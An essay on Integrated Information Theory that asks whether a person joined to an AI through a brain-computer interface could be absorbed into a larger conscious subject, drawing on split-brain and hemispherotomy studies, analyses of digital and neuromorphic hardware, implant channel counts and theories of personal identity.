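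The experiment can't show which of these interpretations is correct, because it measured connectivity and not φs. If the third is correct, one subject becomes two during an ordinary drive and one again when the GPS speaks, without the driver noticing. IIT allows the same kind of switching for Ruth, who might be absorbed while she and the machine work on a problem together and become a separate subject again when she stops for lunch.

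### Putting half a brain to sleep

Before some epilepsy operations, doctors use the Wada test to locate a patient's language and memory. They anaesthetise one hemisphere, question the patient, let the hemisphere recover and repeat the procedure on the other side. *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (Blackmon, 2021) quotes a patient who looked at objects while the left hemisphere was anaesthetised. The patient felt every name on the tip of the tongue but "had no words."

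Blackmon argues that the left hemisphere can't have noticed this, so the right presumably did, perhaps with some deeper structures. But to notice that you have lost your words, you must have experienced having them. He concludes that the right hemisphere was already conscious before the test, when the whole brain was conscious too. That would be one subject inside another, which no exclusion principle allows.

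Blackmon imagines doctors who believe in exclusion telling the waking hemisphere that its memories of being conscious that morning are misleading, and that it will stop being conscious again when they revive the other side. The same reasoning applies to stroke patients who notice an ability disappearing. Since almost any region of the brain might survive the loss of some other region, he accepts that an ordinary head contains an astronomical number of overlapping subjects.

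Defenders of IIT can reply that the complex shrinks when the drug takes effect and grows again when it wears off. Blackmon thinks they must then say either that the right hemisphere falsely remembers having words, or that it remembers what it was like to be something else, the whole brain.

However, the dilemma assumes that the one who remembers is a piece of tissue. If the patient is instead a person whose complex can gain and lose neurons, she had language a minute ago and now correctly remembers having it. The right hemisphere contains memories from that time whether or not it was a separate subject then. Blackmon also objects that a magnetic pulse can disable a patch of cortex for milliseconds, so the reply implies very short-lived subjects. But if the same person continues through such changes, no subject has to begin or end with each pulse.

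On both views, then, we should expect patients to notice a loss. We should expect the same of Ruth if engineers switched off her link after twenty years. She might say that she had been there the whole time and that the machine had suddenly gone quiet. She could say this whether she had been a subject inside a larger one or her brain had just become a subject again, with memories it had stored while it was part of something else.

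A more drastic operation, hemispherotomy, completely disconnects a diseased hemisphere but leaves it alive in the skull. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues scanned 26 people who had had this surgery (*Default mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*). The isolated hemispheres still showed activity in a network that scientists associate with introspection and consider necessary, though not sufficient, for consciousness. If such a hemisphere is conscious, it cannot communicate this. The surgery might have created a second subject or separated one that already existed, and the scans would look the same in both cases.

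### What could separate exclusion from overlap

De Haan and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on speech or hands. A split-brain patient would choose one of four options by imagining the activity assigned to it, and researchers would use a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two choices regularly differed, it would be hard to maintain that there was only one conscious agent. The test could help settle how many subjects there are after the operation, but not whether one subject can exist inside another.

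Cochrane describes an experiment that bears more directly on overlap. Researchers would try to change how a pain feels to one Hogan twin without changing how it feels to the other. If they succeeded, the twins would have separate pains, which is compatible with both views. If even a perfectly precise intervention could never change the pain for only one twin, that would be strong evidence for a shared experience and against exclusion. Nobody can control brain activity that precisely, and the procedure would be far too invasive to try on the twins.

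Ruth's situation requires evidence of nesting. In BT's case, that means evidence that his whole brain experienced "key" and "ring" together while his right hemisphere had a separate experience of "key" alone. His reports can't show this, because a subject in his right hemisphere would have no voice of its own, and whatever it did with his left hand, the whole of BT would be doing too.

Researchers would need a measure of consciousness that doesn't rely on reports. They could first check it on people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthetic. If it then gave a positive result for both BT's right hemisphere and his whole brain, someone who believes in overlap would count two subjects, while someone who believes in exclusion would say the measure had detected the same subject twice, once from part of its physical basis and once from all of it.

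## Which machines and interfaces could take part

Ruth can be absorbed only if the machine she is linked to can be part of a conscious subject, however wide the link becomes. The earlier examples assumed that it could, by giving her AI neuromorphic hardware, but almost all AI, including Grok, runs on ordinary digital chips. Integrated information theory treats the two kinds of hardware very differently, and its proponents have analysed one small conventional computer in full.

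### A computer that copies a network

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared a simple network with a computer that simulates it. The network has four units, P, Q, R and S, which are each either ON or OFF. The computer has 117 units and the same basic design as a laptop, with separate parts for storing data, storing the program and calculating. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, summarise how it works:

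1. Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold the program, which encodes the rules for how the network's state changes.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one signal from many, combines the data with the program to find the next state.
4. Buffer units store the answer until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer needs eight updates to do what the network does in one. Apart from that, the two go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

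The researchers applied IIT to both and found that the four-unit network was a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had a φs of zero. It split into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6, and the result was much the same whatever state the computer was in. They then programmed the computer to imitate a different four-unit network. The new network's cause-effect structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer's small complexes hardly changed. So if IIT is right, any experience this computer has does not depend on what it is simulating.

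The clock alone can explain why a machine of this kind scores zero. It drives the registers, but the registers don't affect the clock, so the connection is one-way, as with an implant that only records.

Leaving out the clock doesn't produce a large complex either, because the computer has bottlenecks, narrow passages that many signals have to share. P can affect Q directly in the original network, but in the computer the register for P can affect the register for Q only through the multiplexer, which serves all four registers. A cut near the multiplexer separates large parts of the machine while disrupting little, so the machine's weakest link is very weak. Marshall and colleagues argue that a computer of this design would still break up into small complexes even if engineers extended it to simulate any system they liked.

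The comparison is partly out of date because, under the 2025 revision of φs, any system without noise scores zero. Neither the four-unit network nor the computer has noise, so both would score zero. The researchers now propose adding randomness to the systems they compare, which would change the numbers. But adding noise to the clock wouldn't make it receive signals from the registers, so the whole computer would still score zero.

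### Viewing the computer at a coarser scale

One could naturally object that 117 units is the wrong level of detail, since IIT also considers coarser descriptions. Someone who looked only at the four data registers, once every eight updates, would see them do exactly what the four-unit network does, so it seems the computer should contain the same complex as the network.

It doesn't, because IIT requires each larger unit to be more integrated than anything inside it. A larger unit that behaved like Q would have to include the register for Q and the circuits that work out Q's next state. Those circuits are in the multiplexer and the program registers, which P, R and S also need. The register and circuits together aren't integrated, so they don't meet the requirement. The groups of units that meet it don't correspond to anything in the simulation, and they still have to communicate through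 the bottlenecks.

Albantakis and colleagues apply the same requirement to computer models of brains. They think a real neuron is probably integrated enough to count as a unit, but a simulated neuron is not.

The theory's proponents were once less strict. When Tononi and Koch (2015) discussed whether the internet could be conscious, they suggested treating each connected computer as one unit and ignoring what was inside it. If each computer became more or less likely to be ON depending on how many ON signals it received, the internet could in principle be arranged into a complex with a high score, although it doesn't work that way now. This arrangement would fail the current requirement, because a computer that breaks up into small complexes can't serve as a single unit.

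The requirement exists because a system shouldn't count as an integrated whole if its components aren't integrated themselves. This is sensible, but nobody has calculated that a neuron meets the requirement. If neurons fail it, they would be disqualified as units of Ruth's complex, along with the computer. Anyone who drops the requirement has to take conventional hardware more seriously as a possible part of a subject.

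### What happens if Ruth's AI runs on ordinary chips

Under the current version of IIT, linking Ruth's brain to an AI on conventional chips should not end her as a separate conscious subject. Any candidate system that includes one of the machine's clocks has zero integrated information. A candidate that leaves out the clocks but includes much of the rest of the machine is only weakly integrated across the machine's bottlenecks, so it should have far less integrated information than her cortex. At most, a few circuits next to the electrodes might become part of her complex.

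Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, expect a digital computer to break down into many parts regardless of the software it runs, so an AI that outperformed Ruth at everything would be no more likely to absorb her than a pocket calculator would. Adding channels to the link wouldn't change this, because the machine would still break down at the weak points inside it.

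This conclusion extends a result about 117 units to data centres with trillions of transistors, and nobody has done the calculation at that size. The chips that run large AI models carry out thousands of multiplications in parallel, so they are much less sequential than the small computer was. But they still have clocks and fetch numbers from shared memory, so the argument probably applies to them too.

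Tononi and Koch give another reason to expect this. Each element in a digital circuit is connected to only a few others, whereas a neuron in the cortex typically has thousands of connections. They suspect that such sparse wiring gives a computer its greatest causal power at the speed of its clock. A one-gigahertz chip ticks 100 million times in the tenth of a second that they allow for a single human experience.

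An ordinary chip could still harm Ruth in other ways. Strong stimulation from any source might shrink or break up her own complex, as described earlier.

The conclusion also doesn't carry over to other theories. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to what a system does with information, so on most versions, software on ordinary chips could form part of a workspace. If we added a rule that only the largest workspace is conscious, a sufficiently well-connected Grok could absorb Ruth. The type of chip protects her only if IIT is right about how consciousness depends on physical causes.

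### Neuromorphic chips

In a neuromorphic chip, the artificial neurons can send signals directly to one another. Marshall and colleagues say that this hardware lacks the bottlenecks of an ordinary computer and is therefore better suited to integrated information. Albantakis and Tononi hold that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met all of IIT's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. Koch goes further and thinks neuromorphic hardware is necessary for building human-level consciousness, according to *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test*, CBMM's summary of his lecture at MIT.

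So far these are expectations. In 2025, Marshall and colleagues proposed to model a small neuromorphic computer, program it to imitate another system and compare the two, as Findlay and colleagues had done with the conventional computer. They describe three possible findings:

- The neuromorphic computer has little causal structure of its own.
- It has a rich structure that is unrelated to what it is simulating.
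- It has a rich structure that matches what it is simulating.

The last two are very different for someone interested in whether the machine has humanlike experiences, but they are almost equally worrying for Ruth, because the machine could help absorb her without contributing anything that resembles human thought.

A chip is easier to analyse than a brain in one respect, because its designers know how each circuit responds to the others and can work out the transition probabilities without years of experiments. But the bottlenecks in the 117-unit computer let the researchers take shortcuts in the calculation, whereas a neuromorphic chip would need the full search through candidates and cuts. Marshall and colleagues hope to use approximations for this search, after checking them against small systems whose exact φs they can calculate.

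A complete analysis of the chip would answer only part of Ruth's question. If it showed that the chip divides into tiny complexes, that would be good evidence that most of the chip couldn't join her. If it showed that the chip forms one large complex, we still wouldn't know how strong a link would have to be to absorb her, because nobody can calculate φs for her brain.

The label "neuromorphic" isn't enough to determine what IIT implies about a product. Intel's Loihi research chips, for example, use shared digital circuits that update many artificial neurons in turn. Physically, they are closer to the computer with the multiplexer than to a piece of cortex. BrainScaleS, a European system that Marshall and colleagues suggest for their simulations, is a more plausible candidate because it has separate analogue circuits for its neurons. However, it sends signals between them through shared digital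 channels, which might create a new bottleneck. It also runs roughly a thousand times faster than a brain, so engineers would have to slow it down before its circuits and Ruth's neurons could influence each other on the same timescale.

### Growing the interface from living neurons

Another way to avoid the limits of computer hardware is to make part of the interface from brain cells. On 17 November 2026, the US patent office granted Neuralink a patent for this. As Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains, technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where the cells would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons' activity, and light would carry signals to them. Neuralink's present implant has fine threads that enter the cortex, each displacing some tissue.

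Transplanted neurons would have many of the features that ordinary chips lack. They are noisy, they work at the brain's speed, and each can form many connections. Signals would probably run in both directions, because the patient's neurons must affect the transplanted cells for the device to read the brain, and the transplanted cells must affect the patient's neurons for the device to write to it. IIT gives no reason to treat such cells differently from the ones Ruth was born with. If they connected densely enough with her cortex, they could join her complex.

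But the camera and the light source would still stand between the living cells and the AI. If the AI ran on conventional chips, Ruth's complex might gain some new neurons while the AI remained outside it, connected by the same kind of link as before. The risk of absorption would be greater if the tissue connected her brain to something that could be part of a complex, such as a neuromorphic machine, a large culture of living neurons or another person's cortex. Nobody has calculated φs for any of these combinations, and a patent doesn't show that the interface works.

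Two of the twelve inventors on the patent, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, left Neuralink and founded a rival, Science Corporation, in 2021. Science is developing its own interfaces with living neurons, so at least two companies are interested in the approach.

### How wide today's links are

If a machine could be part of a subject, its link to the brain matters. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 channels, or separate streams of signals from the brain. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* in November 2026 that the company had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission from US regulators for a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The number of users has risen quickly, with seven people receiving the implant at a single London hospital between October and December 2025, according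 to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

| Device | Channels or electrodes | Direction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's N1 | 1,024 | Records | More than 30 |
| Paradromics' Connexus | 421 | Records | Early trial |
| Synchron's Stentrode | 16 | Records | 10 |
| Science Corporation's PRIMA | 378 | Stimulates | 38 in its main trial |
| CorTec's Brain Interchange | 32 | Records and stimulates | Research use |

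Synchron's device has few electrodes because surgeons place it in a blood vessel, without opening the skull. The count of ten patients comes from Sacra, an investment research company. PRIMA is a chip that sits under the retina and stimulates the cells there. Arena Magazine's *a quest for consciousness* reports that the chip restored useful central vision to trial patients in late 2025. PRIMA is the only device in the table that doesn't touch the brain or its blood vessels.

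Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, said at its launch in January 2026 that it wanted to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue. This approach might eventually reach far more neurons, but it is still a research plan, with no channel count to compare with the others.

Most of the devices work in one direction, which on IIT is enough to rule out absorption. Some medical implants work in both. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, which US regulators approved in 2013, detects the beginning of a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. If such implants count as brain-computer interfaces, the technology website Live in the Future goes too far in claiming that every current commercial interface only reads from the brain. CorTec's system can also record and stimulate, on 32 channels, according to glia.ca's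 *Brain-Computer Interfaces*. These two-way links carry very little information.

The number of electrodes on a device can be misleading. The same directory lists a research implant with 65,536 electrodes but only 1,024 channels, so it can use only a small fraction of them at once. Channels can also stop working. Live in the Future reports that 85% of the threads in Noland Arbaugh's Neuralink implant pulled back within a month of surgery, leaving about 150 of his 1,024 channels working. He kept control of his cursor after engineers changed the software.

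### Comparing channels with nerve fibres

The corpus callosum has 200 million fibres, roughly 195,000 for each of the 1,024 channels in a Neuralink implant. The implants of 30 Neuralink users have about 31,000 channels in total. According to its roadmap, the company aims to have more than 25,000 channels in one implant by 2028, which would still leave about 8,000 fibres per channel. Going from 1,024 channels to 200 million requires nearly 18 doublings. Ruth's engineers could manage that in twenty years if they doubled the number of channels almost every year, but there is no sign in current devices that anyone knows how to do this.

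Nobody knows how many connections it would take to join a brain to a machine, and the number could be fewer than 200 million. A centimetre of corpus callosum kept BT's hemispheres in contact. If it contained a tenth of the original fibres, that would be 20 million, which is still almost 20,000 times the number of Neuralink's channels.

A channel is also different from a fibre. One recording electrode can pick up several nearby neurons, so in some ways a channel is worth more than a fibre. But a stimulating electrode usually activates many neurons together. Sending the same signal to a thousand neurons doesn't provide a thousand independent connections, and this redundancy tends to lower φs. The useful number for absorption would be the number of neurons and machine units that can affect one another separately, which manufacturers have no reason to publish.

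The location of the electrodes also matters. Neuralink's, Paradromics' and Synchron's devices mostly record from movement areas towards the front of the brain, because their users want to move cursors or speak. If Koch is right that experience depends mainly on the back of the cortex, an implant with many more channels than today's might still connect mostly to tissue outside the user's main complex. An implant that sent images to the visual cortex and read signals from it would be a better candidate for absorption, even with fewer channels.

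### Delay

Signals crossing the corpus callosum typically take from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds. Electronic links can be nearly as quick. In tests on sheep in 2025, Paradromics reported sending more than 200 bits a second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds. That rate is twice what Musk gives for human communication at its best, although the link carried signals in only one direction.

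Delay could affect absorption because IIT measures how a system's present state affects its state one step later. Suppose the best time step for Ruth's brain is a tenth of a second, and a message takes three-tenths of a second to travel through the AI and back. One step after her neurons send the message, it hasn't yet affected any other part of her brain. Cutting the link would make no difference to that step, so the link wouldn't count as a direct connection.

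We could include a slow link in two ways. One is to count all the circuits that pass the message along as units in the system, but they would form a long chain that is easy to cut. The other is to use a longer time step, such as half a second, but we would then lose much of the detail of how Ruth's neurons affect one another, and the joined system would have to beat the score her brain gets at its own best time step. So a link with a delay much longer than a tenth of a second probably can't absorb her, however many channels it has. This is an inference from how the theory works, and the tenth of a second is only an estimate.

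The AI's computing time is also part of the delay. A model that takes two seconds to produce an answer is extremely slow on this timescale, even if the electrodes are fast. The parts of the machine most likely to join Ruth's complex would be circuits that respond immediately to individual neurons, and these might have little to do with the capabilities that made her want the AI.

### Max Hodak's plan to redraw the border

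Most implant companies say they aim to treat paralysis, speech loss or blindness. Max Hodak wants to treat blindness too, but he also wants to find out how the activity of billions of neurons combines into a single experience, which neuroscientists call the binding problem. He says in an interview reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder* that solving it would let engineers talk about "redrawing the border around a brain". The new border might include four hemispheres, or a device.

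Joining four hemispheres would be the same as Koch's experiment with two joined brains, which he expects to end both people as separate subjects. Hodak's plan would do this only if an exclusion principle prevents subjects from overlapping. If subjects can overlap, engineers might create a new subject that includes all four hemispheres while the two original subjects remained.

Hodak believes that testing theories of consciousness requires large brain-computer interfaces, because to know that a theory is right, "you have to see it for yourself". This could work for some questions. If a man's visual cortex were linked to a device and he had a new kind of experience, he would have better evidence of it than any scientist looking at a scan. But his experience wouldn't show whether an exclusion principle was true. If he and a larger subject both existed during the experiment, neither would notice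 the other by examining its own experience. If only the larger subject existed, it would have nothing to compare itself with.

### Adding a loop to someone's consciousness

A project at the University of Montreal aimed to extend a person's consciousness without surgery. In 2022, the psychologist Karim Jerbi and his graduate student Jordan O'Byrne had a grant of just over $88,000 from FQXi, a foundation that supports research on basic questions in science. The project's title was "Quale weaving", as FQXi's *Quale weaving* records, and a quale is the felt quality of an experience. The two researchers explained their design to Chipkin (2022), in *Expanding the Mind (Literally)*:

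1. A participant looks at an ambiguous picture, such as a fractal, while a scanner records the magnetic fields that her neurons produce. This technique is called magnetoencephalography, or MEG.
2. An algorithm, trained on recordings of people looking at pictures, guesses what she is seeing. It might detect that she has begun to see a face in the pattern.
3. The computer changes the picture to look more like a face.
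4. The new picture changes her brain activity, and the process repeats.

O'Byrne said IIT predicts that if the exchange is fast and rich enough in both directions, the device will become "indistinguishable from just another part of the brain" as far as consciousness is concerned. He argued that talking to a friend or playing a video game doesn't normally do this because the loop is too slow or the information too simple. The researchers planned to vary how tightly the brain and the pictures were coupled and look for a threshold at which the participant's experience changed.

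The researchers planned to detect a change mainly through participants' own reports. Participants would describe the experience freely and complete a questionnaire designed for studies of psychedelic drugs. They would also watch a recording of the pictures they had seen in the loop and rate how closely it matched their experience. The last test is the most useful because participants see the same pictures with and without the loop. A large difference between the two experiences would mean that the pictures alone couldn't explain the one in the loop.

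However, other explanations would remain. People often feel differently about events they control, so a picture that responds to someone's thoughts might feel strange or absorbing for that reason. Jerbi compared the expected effect to "flow", in which skilled gamers feel at one with a game. Flow can be explained without IIT, and it can occur without the console being part of the gamer's brain.

IIT's current proponents also have good reasons to doubt the prediction. The loop runs through a conventional computer, which their own analysis suggests can't form part of a large complex. Signals leave the brain as magnetic fields, with each measurement combining the activity of thousands of neurons, and return through a screen and the participant's eyes, so the loop looks much more like Arbaugh's loop through his cursor than like a corpus callosum. The joined system would also need more integrated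 information than the brain alone, a requirement that O'Byrne's summary of the theory in the interview left out.

Jerbi thought a positive result would strongly support IIT without proving it. If nothing happened, he thought, either the theory had a problem or "our implementation was simply too restricted". Because the setup used a computer and a screen, the second explanation would be much more likely, so a null result should barely lower confidence in IIT. Jerbi and O'Byrne do not appear to have published any results from the loop since 2022.

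Tononi and Koch had suggested a version that fits the theory better. A small neuromorphic circuit would be connected to a person's brain to test whether her experience changes when the circuit becomes part of her main complex and stays the same when it doesn't. Using a physical circuit avoids the problem with the conventional computer, and the circuit connects to the brain directly instead of through the eyes.

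But a circuit can change what someone experiences just by sending signals, as a camera or a cochlear implant does, without being part of any complex. To test IIT in particular, researchers would need a case in which the theory predicts a change that signalling alone wouldn't cause. They could create one by disabling the circuit while it was silent, because under IIT disabling a unit removes it from the complex even if it was silent at the time. IIT predicts that the participant's experience would change at that moment, although the circuit sent nothing to her brain before or after. Her neurons would therefore behave exactly as they would have otherwise, and she would give the same answer if someone asked whether she had noticed anything.

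## Whether joining brain and machine slowly avoids the loss

According to IIT, the pace of joining a brain to a machine makes no difference by itself to which subjects exist at the end. Ruth might hope she was protected because her engineers took twenty years, but under IIT their slowness alone would not protect her. People who write about moving minds into machines often recommend going slowly. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, is confident that the safest way to replace a brain with a computer is to do it gradually.

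The calculation that Albantakis and colleagues set out uses only a system's present state and its transition probabilities, so how the system came to be wired doesn't affect the result. Suppose surgeons joined another woman to an identical machine in one afternoon, and her brain and machine ended up with the same wiring as Ruth's and the same units ON. The calculation would give the same complexes in both cases, so if Ruth had been absorbed, the other woman would have been too.

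Slowness could still matter indirectly. Brains rewire themselves with use, so twenty years with a link may produce wiring that no surgeon could install in an afternoon, and the new wiring might have a different complex. A slow route also has more intermediate stages, which may affect whether one of the subjects at the end is still Ruth, though not how many subjects there are.

### Widening a link or growing a brain

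Suppose the machine is already complete and a subject when Ruth gets her link, and engineers then add fibres one at a time. This is Koch's thought experiment with a machine in place of Egnor, and we can call it the widening route. Ruth's complex keeps the same border until the joined system scores higher than her brain, then expands to include the whole machine at once. If brain and machine have 1,000 units each, one extra fibre takes the physical basis of the subject from 1,000 units to 2,000. Adding the fibres over a century would delay this step but not make it smaller.

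On the growing route, engineers start with no machine and attach a few units to the edge of Ruth's complex. They connect the units densely in both directions, wait until the units have become part of the complex, and then attach a few more. Suppose her complex has 1,000 units, far fewer than a real brain would have, and the engineers add ten a month, or 1% of the original number.

| Month | Units in the complex | Share added that month | Share that are Ruth's original neurons |
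|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| 1 | 1,010 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 50 | 1,500 | 0.7% | 67% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 240 | 3,400 | 0.3% | 29% |

It is hard to say when the original subject ends. Strictly, Ruth is absorbed in the first month, but by that standard the growing route absorbs her 240 times and the widening route only once. A gain this small is probably no worse than the changes that Tononi and Koch expect in anyone's main complex from moment to moment. She might instead end in month 101, when machine units first outnumber her neurons, but nothing special happens to her that month, since engineers add ten units as they do every month.

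Chalmers discusses a similar case, in which surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with silicon circuits that work in the same way. After 100 months, no neurons are left. If the man, Dave, survives each month, he survives the whole process. Anyone who thinks he doesn't survive has to say in which month he dies, and Chalmers can then repeat the story with smaller replacements until the fatal step is replacing a single neuron. If replacing one neuron could kill Dave, then people might also die when they lose neurons naturally, which happens to everyone.

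A critic can reply that survival comes in degrees. Dave mostly survives from one month to the next, but less of him survives over a year, and by the end the process has killed him. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, partly because the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too.

Ruth is better off than Dave in that she keeps all her neurons, but worse off in that her new units are meant to change how her mind works. Dave's circuits copy whatever they replace, so his mind works the same way in month 100 as at the start. Chalmers thinks a person could probably survive even a complete overhaul of Ruth's kind if it happened one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. That continuity depends on her memories and character, which the table doesn't measure.

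The border of Ruth's complex also may not move at the same pace as the surgery. The complex grows each month only if the enlarged set has a higher φs than last month's complex has by itself, and adding a unit can lower φs. Suppose the units added in month 40 are badly connected, and the complex stays at 1,390 units. The engineers keep attaching ten a month until, in month 60, a new connection closes a loop and gives the full set of 1,600 units the highest φs. Ruth's complex then gains 210 units at once. The complex could also shrink, as one of Albantakis and colleagues' complexes did when a slight rewiring reduced it from six units to four. Because nobody can calculate φs for a brain, the engineers could not check which of these things had happened.

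### An artificial extension of the cortex

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) contains a proposal that resembles the growing route. Sotala and Valpola describe an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would work with the cortex as seamlessly as parts of the cortex work with each other. They believe this is feasible because most cortical areas seem to process information using variations of one basic method. In experiments on young animals, for example, the part of the cortex that normally handles sound developed visual representations when surgeons connected it to signals from the eyes. Rats with electrodes in their motor and visual cortices have also learned to adjust activity in the motor cortex by using feedback delivered to the visual cortex. Sotala and Valpola regard the rats' device as a first step towards an exocortex.

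Their account of how the two would become one mind relies on a model of attention called biased competition. Each cortical area has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas help one interpretation win. As a result, different areas tend to settle on the same object at the same time. An exocortex would be integrated with the mind once it had enough connections to the brain for each to change which interpretation won in the other.

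The cortex and exocortex can't join on the day of surgery, because each has to learn what the other's signals predict. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years. They also think the joining would not feel like anything in particular, because people are not aware of where in the brain their thinking happens. For instance, long-term memories gradually move from the hippocampus to the cortex without anyone noticing.

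Biased competition concerns how each side affects the other's activity, so it doesn't test whether the two form one complex. If the exocortex ran on conventional chips, it might bias the competition in Ruth's cortex all day and still, according to IIT, remain outside her complex. On suitable hardware, the same learning could make it part of her complex.

Sotala and Valpola expect an exocortex to take over more and more functions as the brain ages, until the person exists only in the exocortex. Suppose this happens to Ruth. Up to month 240, she could at least say that every neuron she started with was still part of her. The engineers then stop adding units, and ten of her original neurons die each month. By month 340, all 2,400 units in her complex are artificial, although no month since month 240 has changed the complex by even half a per cent.

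They also imagine that people could train their exocortices to use a standard interface, so that two strangers could link up and communicate immediately, as strangers who speak the same language can. But this would undo the advantage of having gone slowly. Ruth could spend twenty years growing a wide, well-integrated link in tiny steps, then connect it to someone else's and pass the threshold for merging in an afternoon.

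### Who the subject is afterwards

An exclusion principle only determines how many subjects there are at a given moment. To find out whether one of them is still Ruth, we also need a view about identity over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 17% a biological one and 12% the view that identity is a further fact. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

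One test is whether most of the physical basis stays the same. The growing route passes it every month. On the widening route, all of Ruth's 1,000 units are still in the complex after the threshold, but they make up half of it if the machine has 1,000 units and a tenth if it has 9,000. With 9,000, the machine has a better claim than Ruth to be the subject that continues, because most of the new complex used to be the machine's. With a machine of ten units, crossing the threshold would be no worse than one month of growth. On this test, the danger depends on how much is added at once and hardly at all on how many years came before.

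If a person simply is her brain, Ruth survives the threshold as a living brain, but she could still stop being a subject in her own right. Blackmon points out that IIT implies that one physical system can be conscious while an exact physical duplicate of it is not. Ruth's brain just after the threshold could be such a duplicate of her brain just before it.

Another test, associated with the philosopher Barry Dainton, is whether her stream of experience continues without a break. Dainton holds that experiences belong together because of a basic relation called co-consciousness, which also connects experiences that follow one another closely, such as the end of one note and the beginning of the next. A chain of these connections is a stream. He thinks a person can survive dreamless sleep as long as she keeps the capacity for such a stream. IIT's supporters need a similar allowance, because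 Tononi and Koch expect an ordinary brain's main complex to break down into small ones in deep sleep, and nobody thinks a different person wakes up.

Chalmers argues that Dave survives gradual replacement if he is awake throughout, because his consciousness continues from each moment to the next and so forms a single stream through the whole process. The same argument works at least as well for the growing route, where Ruth doesn't lose any neurons.

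It works less well for widening. Suppose Ruth crosses the threshold while a kettle is whistling. She hears the whistle before crossing, and the larger subject hears it afterwards, along with whatever the machine contributes. If the experiences of the whistle before and after the crossing are co-conscious, her stream has merged into a larger one. If Koch is right that the original minds vanish, one stream stops and another starts, and nobody hears the whole whistle. IIT's formulas can't settle which of these happens, because they identify a subject and its experience at one moment and include no rule for linking successive experiences into a stream.

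Even if her stream continues, the machine's may continue into the same larger stream. By Chalmers's reasoning, both original subjects would then survive as the new one. But they were two distinct subjects, so they can't both be strictly identical to it.

Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. If the link between brain and machine widens gradually, the one extra fibre that crosses IIT's threshold doesn't erase a memory or change an ambition. Relation R is therefore undisturbed at the moment when, according to IIT, a subject disappears.

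The psychological danger comes from years of sharing a mind with the machine, and going slowly does help with it. Suppose the machine's influence breaks a tenth of the remaining links between Ruth and her original self every year. After twenty years, about 12% are left. If engineers made the same change overnight, she would wake with 12% of the links she had when she went to bed. She would fail Parfit's standard for strong connectedness, which requires at least half the number of direct links that people normally have from one day to the next. If the change is spread over twenty years, she never comes close to failing on any day, and a chain of strong connections makes her continuous with her original self.

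The psychological test is harder to apply when the machine has memories of its own. Sotala and Valpola call the result of merging Albert and Bob "Albob". On some psychological theories, Albob is both of them. On theories that don't allow two people to become the same later person, Albob may be someone new, in which case Albert and Bob no longer exist. Either way, Albob would probably feel that he was both men, because he would remember both lives.

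| Test | Growing, from one month to the next | Growing, from start to finish | Widening, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the physical basis | Passes | All original neurons remain at month 240, but they are 29% of the complex | Depends on the size of the machine |
| Unbroken stream of experience | Passes | Passes | Passes if her stream runs into the larger one |
| Psychological continuity | Passes | Passes, though the direct links may be few | Passes, unless a theory rules out two people becoming one |

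The tests give conflicting results about a single moment on the widening route, but on the growing route they conflict only when we compare distant stages. It is therefore reasonable to prefer the growing route, provided that the border of the complex actually moves slowly.

None of this settles whether absorption is as bad as death. Koch describes it as death, while Sotala and Valpola leave open whether two minds that merge completely have died to produce a new one, and whether forcing someone to merge would be equivalent to murder. Ruth may lose very little at the threshold if she mainly wants her memories and projects to continue. But if she cares about having a point of view that is hers alone, she loses it completely, even if every test indicates that she is still there.

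### Whether one fibre could make so much difference

The fibre that takes the joined system past the threshold is just like the millions that engineers have already added, so it seems incredible that this one should remove a subject. *Mind is uncountable*, a post on an internet forum, makes the same point by reversing Koch's story. A surgeon splits a patient's brain by cutting one fibre at a time while the patient is awake. There is one experience at the beginning and two at the end, so if the split happens at an exact moment, a single fibre is responsible. The post rejects this on the principle that a tiny physical change should make only a tiny mental change.

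Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, develop the objection more carefully. They use a case from Roelofs in which someone joins two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. There are four possibilities:

1. The number of subjects never changes.
2. There were never any subjects.
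3. The number changes suddenly.
4. The number changes gradually, or there is a period when it has no definite value.

Roelofs accepts the first, on the view that every collection of things is a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set aside the first two as too radical and argue that the third is a bolder claim than it looks. Its defenders must hold that no possible way of joining two subjects passes through a stage with no definite number of subjects. IIT implies this because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson count these "implausibly sharp lines" against IIT.

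One reply is that nature contains many sudden changes. Water freezes at a particular temperature, and a beam can hold a growing load until it snaps. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that, outside quantum physics, we find intermediate states whenever we look closely enough at such changes.

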